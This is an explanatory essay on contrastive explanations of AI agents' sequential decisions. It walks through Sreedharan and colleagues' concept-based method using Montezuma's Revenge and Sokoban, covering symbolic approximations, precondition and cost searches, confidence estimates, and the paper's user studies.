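# Contrastive explanations of sequential decisions in users' own concepts

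## Why one action rather than another: the question and the words it is asked in

A sequential decision is one of a series of choices in which each action changes the situation for the next. Delivery robots, route planners and game-playing programs all make such decisions. People who watch them often want to know why the program took one action rather than another, and researchers in explainable artificial intelligence call an answer to that question a contrastive explanation. One difficulty is that the program may compute with pixels or bytes of memory, while the person asks about ladders, keys and skulls.

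*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) takes its running example from a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game of ladders, ropes and ledges. The agent (the program that controls the character) starts on the highest platform and has to get to a key. Its plan is to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. A player who sees the jump asks why the agent did not move left instead. The system answers that moving left fails there because the move requires that no skull be on the left, and there is one. The player then asks why the agent did not attack the skull, a move the researchers added to the game. The system answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

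### Fact, foil and the difference between them

In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (the alternative the asker has in mind). The fact in both of the player's questions is the jump. The foil is moving left in the first question and attacking in the second, so the right answers differ.

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton builds his account of explanation on this dependence. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one rather than another country that suffered the same drought. India's failure to store food might explain that. Lipton requires an answer to cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the case where the foil failed to happen.

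Lipton arrived at this by finding a flaw in an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who thought it enough to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis's own example was why he went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, but wanting to be among good friends does not, since he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. The explanation depends on whether Oxford actually sent an invitation.

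The skull exchange passes Lipton's test because the skull blocks moving left but not jumping. "Because the key is over there" is a true reason for jumping, but it doesn't explain jumping rather than moving left, since it is an equally good reason for both.

Lipton admits that his model works well only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients. A single jump offers only one. Ideally, he writes, we would compare a case with itself in a nearby possible world, but nobody can observe that world. With a simulator, the system can do what a historian cannot and put the character back in front of the skull to try the other move. Sreedharan and colleagues require little more than the ability to draw sample experiences from the agent's model, whatever form it takes.

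Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of over 250 social science publications, links this to surprise. People tend to ask about what they find abnormal or unexpected, and the event they expected instead becomes the foil. A stated foil therefore also shows the explainer which part of the system the asker has misunderstood.

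The claim that all why-questions are contrastive is disputed. Miller himself reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject it because they think some questions simply ask how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a split among philosophers of science between those who think all scientific explanation is contrastive and those who think none of it is, along with a view that the disagreement is merely linguistic. The dispute matters little for a player puzzled by a jump, because the player expected something else, and what they expected is the foil.

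The asker may leave the foil unstated, though. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Using the catch-all foil, "rather than not opening it", does not help, since a complete answer would then have to list every cause. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the problem by having the user specify the alternative plan.

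It is also not enough to explain the fact and the foil separately. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that hires Alice and turns down Bob. Both are qualified, and the company wants AI experts, defined as people who publish on AI or work in it. Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. A system could truthfully tell Bob that Alice was hired for her publications and that he would have been hired if he had worked in AI. But these two statements use different criteria, so Bob has to work out the comparison himself. A contrastive answer would tell him that Alice publishes on AI and he does not, which compares them on the same criterion.

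A contrastive question also differs from a hypothetical "what if", though *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that researchers often conflate the two. A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change in the input that would have produced a different outcome, while a contrastive one explains the difference between two given outcomes. Some authors add to the confusion by calling the foil itself "the counterfactual". The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, but a game agent usually has more. The smallest change that would have stopped the jump might be to move the key, and the player would learn nothing from that about attacking the skull. To answer the player's question, the system has to predict what would happen if the character moved left, but the prediction alone, "you would lose",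 doesn't give the reason.

### Plans, policies and symbolic models

A state is one complete situation in the game, including where the character stands, where the skull is, and whether the key is still in place. An action has a cost and either turns one state into the next or ends in failure. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting state to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

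A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. If the skull turned up on a different ledge, a plan made beforehand might walk the character straight into it, whereas a policy would still supply a move (possibly a bad one). Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for arriving at a policy through experience. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the standard sum from time *t* onward:

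G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Each *r* is a reward, and the discount factor γ, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first term can be zero or negative even for the right action, in which case the whole reason for taking that action is in the later terms.

A symbolic model describes a task as named facts and as actions with preconditions, effects and costs. A precondition is a fact that must hold for the action to be possible. A model of the corner with the skull might look like this:

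| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | No skull on the left | Character is one step further left | 1 |
| Jump left | Character is on the ground | Character is past the skull | 2 |
| Attack | None | Skull is gone | At least 500 if a skull is on the left |

Only the precondition for moving left and the cost of attacking come from Sreedharan and colleagues; the other entries are illustrative. The agent need not contain such a table. Sreedharan and colleagues take no position on how an AI system should make decisions, and their method builds a partial symbolic model afterwards to explain those decisions.

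### Why a map of influential pixels falls short

Much of the early work on explaining AI dealt with classifiers, programs that take one input and return one label. In Miller's example of a contrastive answer, an image is labelled as a beetle rather than a spider because the creature in it has six legs. The picture contains everything needed for the answer. For a question like this, it may be enough to use a saliency map, a popular technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

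A saliency map of the game might highlight the skull. The player would then know that the skull influenced the jump, but not whether touching it is fatal or it is something to collect. The map would help even less with the attack, because no part of the screen shows a cost of 500. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that methods of this type can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with its consequences.

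One could instead run the foil on screen to show the player what happens. Sreedharan and colleagues objected that watching a demonstration takes effort and that the player may still not recognise why the move was invalid or why the attack had such a high cost. Demonstrations also scale badly. Baier and colleagues point out that even a plain plan can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, which makes it hard to convey what the agent intends to do, let alone why.

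Research on explaining reinforcement learning has concentrated on single actions and whole policies. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explanation methods and sorted the papers by what they explain. They counted 105 on single actions, 192 on whole policies, and only 11 on trajectories, the particular runs of states and actions that an agent goes through. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar, Baier and colleagues had already criticized both common kinds of explanation. They wrote that explanations of isolated actions miss the sequence and that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help.

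A question with a single foil can miss a problem that shows only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. The song's frequency needs explaining, but asking "why this song rather than that one?" will turn up nothing wrong, because the song is a reasonable choice on any one occasion.

### What it takes to refute a foil

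When a plan and a foil start from the same state, the system has to establish that the foil either fails or works but has a higher cost than the plan.

A foil fails if one of its actions is impossible or breaks a hard constraint, or if it runs to the end without reaching the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the second case as an instance of the first by adding an imaginary last action, "finish", whose precondition is that the goal holds. Every failed foil then has a first failing action with an unmet precondition, and naming one such precondition is enough to explain the failure.

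Where the foil does reach the goal, the system has to show that the plan π costs less than the foil π_f from the starting state *I*, or C(I, π) < C(I, π_f). It does not need the foil's exact cost. If attacking costs at least 500 and the agent's whole plan costs 20, the foil costs more whatever its remaining steps are, as long as no step has a negative cost. If the foil reaches the goal for the same cost or less, the system has nothing to refute, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that it could then switch to the user's alternative.

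A refutation of this kind shows that the plan is better than the foil, but not how the agent came to choose the plan. Miller, following earlier authors, calls this a justification and keeps "explanation" for an account of the actual decision process. Sreedharan and colleagues narrow the gap by assuming that the agent's decision-making is sound for its own model of the task. That seems a fair assumption for a planner that searches its model properly. It is a much stronger assumption for a learned policy that behaves oddly, because the skull might be an excellent reason to jump without having influenced the policy's choice.

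### When the words do not match

All of this assumes that the system can express "skull on the left". In the experiments of Sreedharan and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's state was the contents of the game console's memory, which has no entry with that name. Vocabulary mismatch occurs when the terms a system reasons with do not correspond to those its user thinks with. According to a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), this has become hard to avoid because a shared vocabulary is guaranteed only if an expert wrote the system's model, and many modern systems learn their models.

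The mismatch can prevent users from asking a question at all, because they cannot phrase it in the system's terms. A player might wonder why the agent did not wait for a safer moment, but the system only accepts foils made of its own actions. Someone has to translate "wait for a safer moment" into a specific number of idle steps, and may get it wrong.

Perhaps more often, the system can interpret the question but the user cannot understand the answer. A report that a certain byte held a certain value when the agent jumped could be accurate and complete without helping the player understand why it jumped.

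A user may also understand the answer and disagree with it, but be unable to state the objection in a form the system can act on. Suppose the player replies that a skull on the left is harmless while it is rolling away. If the system has a concept for the skull's position but none for its direction, it cannot check the claim. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) treats such gaps as expected in both directions of communication. A system may detect that it lacks a concept while interpreting what a person tells it, or while describing its own model. The remedy may be to add a concept to the system's vocabulary, teach one to the person, or correct a word that the two apply differently.

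Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should adapt to users' vocabulary or both should learn new words. Sreedharan and colleagues place the burden "squarely on the AI systems", which should explain themselves in the user's own vocabulary whatever they use internally. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing human words are not enough, because humans and machines have different concepts, and that the two need new words in common. Their demonstration concerns language models, with one invented word controlling the length of responses and another their variety. This is quite different from explaining the action of a character in front of a skull, for which ordinary words appear to be enough. Ordinary words seem more likely to be inadequate for an agent whose strategy no person has ever named.

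### Questioning and contesting

A player who asks why the agent jumped is questioning the decision. To contest it, the player gives a reason against it in a way that could lead to a change, for example by saying that the agent should have moved left because the skull is harmless when it rolls away. The difference matters more when the decision is about a job or a loan than when it is about a key.

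An answer can satisfy a questioner and still be useless to someone who wants to contest the decision. Miller observes that if the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation might serve better than the true cause. Someone persuaded this way has no reason to object, and anyone who does object will be arguing against a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A contestable answer must commit the system to a claim that could turn out to be false, such as one about a precondition or a cost, and there must be some consequence if it does.

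*Bridging the Gap* says in its first sentence that AI systems should let users contest their decisions. Its conclusion lists among the advantages of symbolic explanations that users can advise the agent and sometimes fix an incorrect model. How to get from contesting a decision to giving such advice or corrections remains poorly explored. The seminar report by Baier and colleagues lists contestable explanation among the field's under-researched challenges, and describes it as meant for settings where neither the user nor the AI is all-knowing or infallible.

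## Explaining a game agent's choice in a player's own terms

The system that tells the player about the skull uses a model that represents the game only as the contents of the console's memory, with no entry for skulls. The method, which Sreedharan and colleagues presented in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, finds the skull by trial and error. The system tries the failed move in many nearby situations, describes each situation in the player's words, and searches for a word that separates the situations where the move works from the one where it failed.

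### What the system has to work with

The method needs a model of the game that it can run, the agent's plan, the player's foil, and a classifier for each of the player's concepts. The model takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns the next state, T(s, a), and a cost, C(s, a). If the action is impossible or kills the character, the model returns a failure state, ⊥. The model can be a game simulator or a neural network that predicts what happens next, and it doesn't have to be readable by people.

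The classifiers translate states into the player's words. To teach the system "skull on the left", someone picks out states where the skull is on the left and others where it isn't, and a standard learning algorithm finds a pattern in the memory contents that tells them apart. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that the system therefore needs a way to show its states to people, as a game can by drawing the screen. K(s) is the set of concepts that hold in state *s*, so a state stored as a long string of bytes becomes something like {skull on the left, on the lowest floor}.

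The system first runs the foil, the player's suggested alternative, in the model to find out whether it fails or only has a higher cost than the agent's plan. It needs the player's terms only to explain why.

### A small model of one corner of the game

"Moving left requires that no skull be on the left" is a piece of a symbolic model. Sreedharan and colleagues define what the whole of that model would have to get right, and they call it a local symbolic approximation. For a chosen region of states, it must have a counterpart a_K for every action *a*, such that in each state *s* of the region

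a_K(K(s)) = K(T(s, a))

C_K(K(s), a) = C(s, a)

The first line means that translating the state into concepts and then applying the symbolic action gives the same concepts as taking the action in the game and translating the result. An action that fails in the game must also fail in the symbolic model. The second line requires an action to have the same cost in both. The symbolic goal is the set of concepts shared by all goal states in the region. If the region includes every state that the plan and the foil pass through, whichever of the two is better in the game is also better in the symbolic model, because the definition preserves failures and costs.

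Restricting the model to a region can make an answer much shorter. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of a sword that protects the character from the skull in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* (PDDL is a standard language for symbolic models). Over the whole game, the precondition for moving left is "not next to the skull, or has a sword". The character can't get a sword on the first screen, so a model of that screen needs only "not next to the skull". This simpler rule is true on the first screen, but it will be wrong on a later screen that has a sword.

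The idea of explaining a single decision with a simple model that holds only near that decision comes from LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method for explaining classifiers. Sreedharan and colleagues say that LIME fits a linear model to machine-generated features, whereas they build a model of actions from words a person has supplied. In the game, a state counts as near if it is within a set number of steps of a state on the plan or the foil.

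The definition is very hard to satisfy if taken literally, because it requires any two states with the same concepts to behave alike under every action. Suppose the character is two steps from the skull in one state and ten steps from it in another, and the player has no word for distance. Both states have the same concepts, but a step to the left puts the character next to the skull in only one of them, so no rule in the player's words can predict the result of that step.

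The method still works because it needs only one precondition, not the whole model, to answer the question about moving left. The player's words therefore only have to separate the states where that move fails from the states where it works. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also describes how to learn every action's preconditions and effects before answering questions, but warns that this could be resource-intensive when there are many actions.

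### Finding the missing precondition

In the player's first foil, the character walks left into the skull and the move fails. The search for a reason goes as follows:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the move fails.
2. Start from a state on the plan or the foil, make a limited number of random moves, and try moving left in the states that come up.
3. Whenever the move works, strike out each listed concept that is absent from that state.
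4. When the sampling budget runs out, offer a concept that is still on the list.

The method assumes that a precondition is a set of concepts that must all hold, with no "or" and no "not". To allow for a reason like "no skull on the left", the researchers add the negation of every concept to the vocabulary. They used ten concepts for each Montezuma screen, which makes twenty with the negations. Exactly ten of the twenty are absent in any given state, so the list starts with ten candidates. Here are five that might be on it, with two invented samples:

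| Absent when the move failed | Sample 1: character has already jumped the skull | Sample 2: character is on the top platform |
|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | Holds | Holds |
| Skull on the right | Holds | Absent, struck out |
| On a ladder | Absent, struck out | |
| Holding the key | Absent, struck out | |
| On the top platform | Absent, struck out | |

A concept can't be a precondition if the move works without it. A move that works while the concept holds is only weak evidence that the concept is a precondition, because it may be present by coincidence, like the skull on the right in the first sample. The search can therefore eliminate candidates but can't confirm one. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that Carbonell and Gil used the same rule in 1990 to learn planning models.

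The system names only one missing precondition even when several are missing, on the principle that people prefer selective explanations. So the player can't conclude that the move would work if the skull were gone.

### Finding a cost that the foil can't avoid

The second foil, attacking the skull, does reach the key, so there is no failed action to explain. The system could simply list the cost of every step, but the player would still not know why the attack is so expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues instead look for a lower bound on the cost that depends on a concept. They call this an abstract cost function:

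C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = the lowest cost of action *a* in any state where c₁, …, c_k all hold

"Attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500" means that C_abs({skull on the left}, attack) is 500. The system estimates this value by sampling states with a skull on the left and taking the lowest attack cost among them.

Adding a concept to the set leaves fewer states to take the minimum over, so the bound can rise but never fall. Suppose that attacking were cheap for a character with a sword. The lowest cost with a skull on the left might then be 1, and the system would need {skull on the left, no sword} to get the bound back up to 500. More concepts can give a stronger bound but also make a longer explanation, so the system looks for a small number of concepts that is still enough to refute the foil. The bounds for the foil's steps must add up to more than the plan's cost:

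C_abs(K₁, a₁) + C_abs(K₂, a₂) + … > C(I, π)

Each Kᵢ is a set of concepts that hold just before step *i* of the foil. The search is greedy, taking the best choice at each step without looking ahead. The first round allows one concept per step. At each step, the search picks the concept with the highest bound and adds that bound to a running total, stopping once the total exceeds the plan's cost. If it reaches the end of the foil first, it starts again with up to two concepts per step, then three, and so on. The player's foil needs only the first round, because the bound on the attack alone exceeds the plan's cost.

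Sreedharan and colleagues say that this search isn't optimal, so a shorter explanation may exist, but that it was effective enough in the cases they tried. It also gets slower as the number of concepts per step grows, since a state where ten concepts hold has 45 pairs and 120 triples to consider. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is better to implement than the version in the main text, which carries out each action before it reads off the concepts, so a skull that was successfully attacked may be gone before it can be included.

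The estimate can be too high but never too low, because the lowest cost in a sample is never below the true lowest cost. If the sampler missed even one attack with a cost below 500, "at least 500" would be false.

### How much a sighting is worth

Players who already suspect the skull will readily accept an answer that mentions it. Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that their system could easily produce answers that confirm what users already believe, because it builds them from concepts that users supply. They describe a similar problem in TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the closest forerunner of their method. TCAV, developed by Kim and colleagues, explains single classifications in terms of human concepts and uses statistical tests to reject unlikely explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues wanted a finer measure, a probability for each explanation.

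Suppose for now that the classifiers are perfect. The system samples a state where moving left works and finds that concept *c* holds there. If *c* is a precondition, it had to hold, so the probability of this sighting was 1. If *c* is not a precondition, the method assumes that it holds as often in states where the move works as it does in general, which is with some probability *p*. If *q* was the probability that *c* is a precondition before the sighting, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

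q / (q + p(1 − q))

With even prior odds, *q* is one half and the result is 1/(1 + p). Each sighting multiplies the odds in favour of *c* by 1/p, so after *n* sightings

confidence = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

If a concept holds in a fifth of all states and in all three observed states where the move works, the confidence is 1/(1 + 0.2³), or about 0.992, because an irrelevant concept would be unlikely to hold in all three by chance. For a concept that holds in 99.9% of states, the same three observations give 1/(1 + 0.999³), or about 0.50, the same as the starting confidence.

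"No skull on the left" is a very common concept because the character is rarely right next to the skull. In the Montezuma experiments, the concepts held in between 0.05% and 20.6% of the sampled states, so their negations held in roughly 79% to 99.95%. The system identified the right precondition for the skull foil, but with a confidence of only about one half. More sampling raises confidence slowly, and at *p* = 0.999 even 500 sightings give a confidence of only 0.62.

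This makes the confidence figure awkward to use. Sreedharan and colleagues intend the system to hold back any explanation whose confidence is below a threshold, which they suggest setting by how much harm a wrong explanation would do. A threshold of 0.7 would have held back the correct answer about the skull. The system found that answer by eliminating every other candidate, which the formula does not take into account. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that if the vocabulary is known to be complete, the search can stop when one candidate is left, because some precondition must have been missing. The figure of one half is better understood as the evidence for the concept from sightings alone.

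The assumption about *p* can also fail. A concept that tends to accompany a real precondition will appear more often than usual in states where the move works, so the estimated confidence that it is itself a precondition will be too high. The general version of the formula corrects for this by using the probability of the concept given the others in the same state. In the experiments, however, the researchers treated all concepts as independent, although they observed that many of those collected from users were correlated or described the same thing.

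The researchers checked the simpler assumption on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For every irrelevant concept, the frequency in states where an action worked was within 0.018 of the overall frequency, which supports the assumption in that game. Another concern is that states from the same random walk have a lot in common, so treating each one as independent evidence would make the confidence too high.

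The confidence in a cost bound has the same form, but *p* is now the proportion of states in which the action costs at least the stated amount. If attacks cost 500 or more in one state out of ten, three expensive attacks with a skull on the left give a confidence of about 0.999. If attacks cost 500 everywhere, *p* is 1 and the confidence stays at one half. That seems right, because "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500" would then be true, but the skull would not affect the cost. The corresponding assumption about costs was less accurate in Sokoban, with differences of up to about 0.11.

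### When a classifier is wrong

Striking out a concept after one absence is safe only if the classifier is never wrong. Suppose the character walks left across an empty floor and the classifier wrongly detects a skull there. The system then strikes out "no skull on the left", even though it is the correct precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in Montezuma, where errors by some of the less accurate classifiers eliminated the correct precondition and left the list empty.

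They therefore changed the search to keep a probability for each candidate and to drop a candidate only when its probability falls below a cutoff, which was 0.01 in the experiments. Let *e* be the chance that the classifier misses a concept that is present, and *f* the chance that it detects one that is absent. Suppose the move works and the classifier reports that *c* is absent. If *c* is a precondition, the report must be a mistake, so its probability is *e*. If *c* is not a precondition, the report may be either a mistake or correct, and its probability is

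p·e + (1 − p)(1 − f)

If both error rates are 1% and the initial confidence is 0.5, one reported absence of a concept that holds in a fifth of states lowers the confidence to about 0.012. That is just above the cutoff, and three later sightings would raise it to about 0.58, so a single mistake no longer eliminates the concept. For a concept that holds in 99.9% of states, the same report lowers the confidence only to about 0.48. Such a concept is absent from only 0.1% of states, so about nine in ten reported absences would be mistakes even if the concept were irrelevant. Very common concepts are therefore hard to eliminate as well as hard to confirm.

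All this relies on knowing the error rates. The researchers estimated them on held-out test examples, and the rates may differ in the part of the game where the foil fails. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, errors matter less for costs because the system can cautiously assume costs lower than those it observed, which at worst makes the explanation longer than necessary.

### Running out of words

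If the classifiers are reliable, an empty list of possible preconditions means that the missing precondition is not in the player's vocabulary. The move failed because some precondition was missing, but it has worked without each of the player's concepts that were absent at the failure, so none of them can be that precondition. In the search for a cost bound, the sign of a missing concept is that the total still doesn't exceed the plan's cost when the system allows as many concepts per step as the vocabulary holds. In both cases the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete and can then ask the player for another concept. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning planning models did not allow for missing concepts.

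However, the player may know the right concepts and lack only the right combination of them. In the version with the sword, a character with a sword can walk into the skull, which eliminates "not next to the skull". Any ordinary step to the left without a sword eliminates "has a sword". The list is then empty, even though the player knows both relevant concepts.

The paper's remedy is to treat "not next to the skull or has a sword" as a single new concept. Any logical formula over the player's concepts can be rewritten as a set of such "or" combinations that must all hold. The system can compute these combinations from the classifiers it already has, so the player has nothing more to do. But ten concepts and their negations give 180 pairs and 960 triples, leaving out trivial ones such as "on a ladder or not on a ladder". Each extra candidate makes it more likely that a wrong one survives.

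A surviving candidate also doesn't prove that the vocabulary is good enough. In one version of Sokoban, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box, and the switch's cell turns from green to pink when the switch is on. Someone who had given the system a concept for the colour but none for the switch would learn that pushing requires a pink cell. This is true in every state of the game, so more sampling would not correct it, but painting the cell pink would not make the box move. The difference hardly matters to a player who only wants to finish the puzzle, but it would matter to someone who wanted to repair the switch.

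The paper proves that a local symbolic approximation exists for any finite region of states and finite set of actions. The proof defines one concept for each state, such as "the game is in state 1". An action's precondition is then that the game is in none of the states where the action fails. (The paper joins these conditions with "or", but they need "and". With "or", any action that failed in two or more states would count as possible everywhere, because the game is never in two states at once.) The proof also specifies effects and costs one state at a time.

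The construction works, but it produces only a lookup table. Telling a player that moving left failed because the game was in state 4,817 is no more helpful than showing them the memory contents. The player needs a guarantee that the concepts they already have are enough, and the proof does not provide one. Whether "skull on the left" and nineteen other concepts are enough depends on the game and the question, so the system has to search to determine this.

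### The game's reasons and the agent's reasons

The player asked why the agent jumped, and the answer describes what happens to anyone who walks into a skull. Baier and colleagues distinguish explanations of a decision and what influenced it, of the algorithm, and of the environment as the agent models it. The answer about the skull is the third kind. Neither search looks at how the agent chose its plan, so the system would give the player the same answer if the plan had come from a program that picked moves at random.

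Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that explanations must give genuine insight into why an agent acted, and that plausible rationalisations after the fact are not acceptable even when the agent's decision procedure can't be interpreted. In his view, an agent should consider alternatives as it plans, store its reasons for preferring one, and retrieve those reasons when asked. He concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice. By this standard, the right answer to "why didn't it attack?" could be that the agent never considered attacking.

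Sreedharan and colleagues reply partly by appealing to their assumption that the agent reasons soundly from its own model. Such an agent's behavior will be consistent with any true statement about that model, including the one about the skull. They concede that real agents may not reason soundly, and that an explanation could then lead people to trust an agent more than they should.

Sreedharan and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that their method can supply what Miller calls a justification even for an agent that reasons badly. In another 2019 paper, Langley calls this a preference account and distinguishes it from a process account, which reports the actual decision process. Sreedharan and colleagues think a preference account is useful when a person and an agent are trying to find a better solution together, and it does seem enough for a player who wants to know how to get past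 the skull.

People easily mistake a preference account for a process account. The search can support "Jumping was better because of the skull", but most people would hear that as the stronger claim "The agent jumped because of the skull". Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest a test that could justify the stronger claim: change the concept in the current state and see whether the agent acts differently. If it still jumps when there is no skull, the skull probably wasn't the reason. They also suggest training the concept classifiers on the activations inside the agent's own neural network. They call these initial strategies and regard the problem as open.

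Langley's alternative is to build agents whose reasoning people can follow from the start. Sreedharan and Kambhampati object to a related approach, which forces an agent to decide using concepts that people understand. They write that this guarantees the agent takes those concepts into account, but limits how well it can perform to what the vocabulary allows. Explaining decisions afterwards lets the agent use whatever representation works best, and lets the system notice when the vocabulary falls short. They acknowledge that the question is still widely debated. The freedom to use any representation is probably worth having in a game, but a loan applicant might well prefer a less capable system whose stated reasons were the ones it used.

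### What the method takes for granted

The method assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. Sreedharan and colleagues say it also works for games of chance if the system runs the foil several times and explains the worst run, the best run or the most likely ones. Always explaining the worst run would make a foil that fails one time in a hundred look as bad as one that fails every time, unless the explanation also included the odds.

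A concept also has to be true or false in a single state. "The skull is rolling away" might not meet this requirement, since the player needs to see at least two moments to know which way the skull is going. For such concepts, the researchers propose training classifiers on sequences of states, and the search would then have to track the history as well.

The player and the agent must also share a set of actions. This is easy in a game with a handful of moves but harder with a robot, which may work in small changes to its joint angles while the person watching thinks in terms of picking things up and putting them down. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that people could teach the system these larger actions by labelling demonstrations.

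Because both searches deal with the foil, they reveal little about why the plan itself works. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could demonstrate its plan, noting the total cost and the concepts that hold at each step. They also do not account for what the player already knows, and describe their explanations as a special case of model reconciliation (correcting the user's model of the task) in which that model is empty.

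Finally, someone has to supply the concepts before the player asks anything. For Montezuma, the researchers chose the concepts and wrote scripts to find examples in the game's memory, about 600 positive ones for most concepts and twice as many negative ones. Few players would have the patience to label that many. Sreedharan and colleagues agree that collecting every concept from the same user could be taxing, and propose a shared database of common concepts for each task. The player would then get answers in words other people had chosen, which may not be the player's own.

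## What the tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban showed

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether the searches found the right reason for a foil's failure or high cost, and whether people preferred the resulting answers and could use them. The searches succeeded on every foil. The results with people were also favourable, but the groups were small, and the paper gives two different numbers for one of the main counts.

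### Where the concepts came from

The researchers chose the ten concepts for each Montezuma screen to capture roughly how the screen works, including why the foils fail there, so they knew in advance that the list included the right explanation.

Sokoban was a harder test because the concepts came from players. It had two variants, each with one box to push onto one target. In the first, a push has a cost of 10 while a switch is off and 1 while it is on. In the second, a push has a cost of 10 in a pink region and 1 elsewhere. People played in a web browser and then listed concepts that seemed relevant to particular actions, with three sample concepts from Pac-Man as a guide. Six people produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch variant, and seven people produced 38 for the other.

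The researchers then edited the lists. They merged descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing, left out strategies, and removed two concepts they couldn't understand from each list. They also dropped concepts that came up too rarely in random play to train a classifier, however much those concepts mattered to the people who suggested them. The searches used 18 concepts for the switch variant and 32 for the pink region.

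As with Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote scripts to find examples of each concept instead of having users pick them out. If a player wrote that the box was "near" a wall, a researcher had to decide how close counted as near. So the classifiers learned the researchers' interpretation of the players' words, which nobody checked with the players.

### What the searches found

Three of the four Montezuma foils were on the first screen: moving right where the plan jumps right, walking off an edge instead of using the ladder, and walking into the skull. The fourth, on another screen, was moving down instead of waiting. A move counted as a failure if it killed the character or had no effect, like trying to walk left while on a ladder. Each Sokoban variant had one foil, which reached the goal but cost more than the plan.

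| Game | Source of the concepts | Concepts used | Average classifier accuracy | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | The researchers | 10 per screen | 99.72% | 0.5044 on average for three foils; 0.8604 for the fourth |
| Sokoban with a switch | Six players | 18 | 99.46% | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban with a pink region | Seven players | 32 | 99.34% | 0.998 |

Counting negations, the search had twice as many candidates as the table lists. For each Montezuma foil, it eliminated all of them except the expected precondition within its budget of 500 samples. The cost searches, with a budget of 750, also found the expected concepts. The Sokoban results are more impressive, because the players' lists might easily have lacked the relevant concept. But the researchers picked the foils and knew or had written the games' rules, so these six successes are little evidence of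 how often the method would fail on questions from players.

The first three Montezuma answers got confidence barely above one half because they involve concepts that hold almost everywhere. Sreedharan and colleagues give the lowest confidence as 0.511 in their main text, but that can't be right if the three foils average 0.5044, as their appendix reports.

The accuracy figures for the two games are hard to compare because the researchers used different proportions of positive and negative examples. For Montezuma, they used two negative examples for every positive one, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right about two thirds of the time. For Sokoban, they used every sample without the concept as a negative example, and had only about 180 to 220 positive ones per concept on average. A Sokoban classifier could therefore miss a rare concept quite often and still have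 high accuracy.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers used the search that tolerates classifier errors. They also raised the classifier probability threshold for detecting a concept on the first screen to 0.55 to reduce false detections.

### Which answer people preferred

In the first study with people, each participant saw about five of the concepts, the agent's plan, a foil, and two explanations of what was wrong with the foil. They chose the explanation they found more useful and rated how complete it was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers had turned the search results into sentences by hand.

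Twenty people chose between two kinds of explanation for Montezuma's Revenge. One showed the state where the foil failed and said that the action was impossible there. The other named the missing precondition, and 19 of the 20 chose it. The result is clear, but the first explanation was a weak alternative because it gave no new information to someone asking why a move failed.

The cost study compared the concept explanation with a better alternative, a list of the cost of each step in the foil. The concept explanation gave a minimum cost for a step when a certain concept holds. In these two examples the minimums happened to equal the exact costs, so people who chose the concept explanation lost no real information about cost and also got a reason for it.

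Sreedharan and colleagues report in their main results table that 16 of 20 participants chose the concept version, and in the appendix that 14 of 20 did. The difference matters. If people had no preference and chose at random, the arithmetic for a one-sided sign test is as follows:

| People choosing the concept version | Chance of at least that many out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.058 |
| 16 | 0.006 |
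| 19 | 0.00002 |

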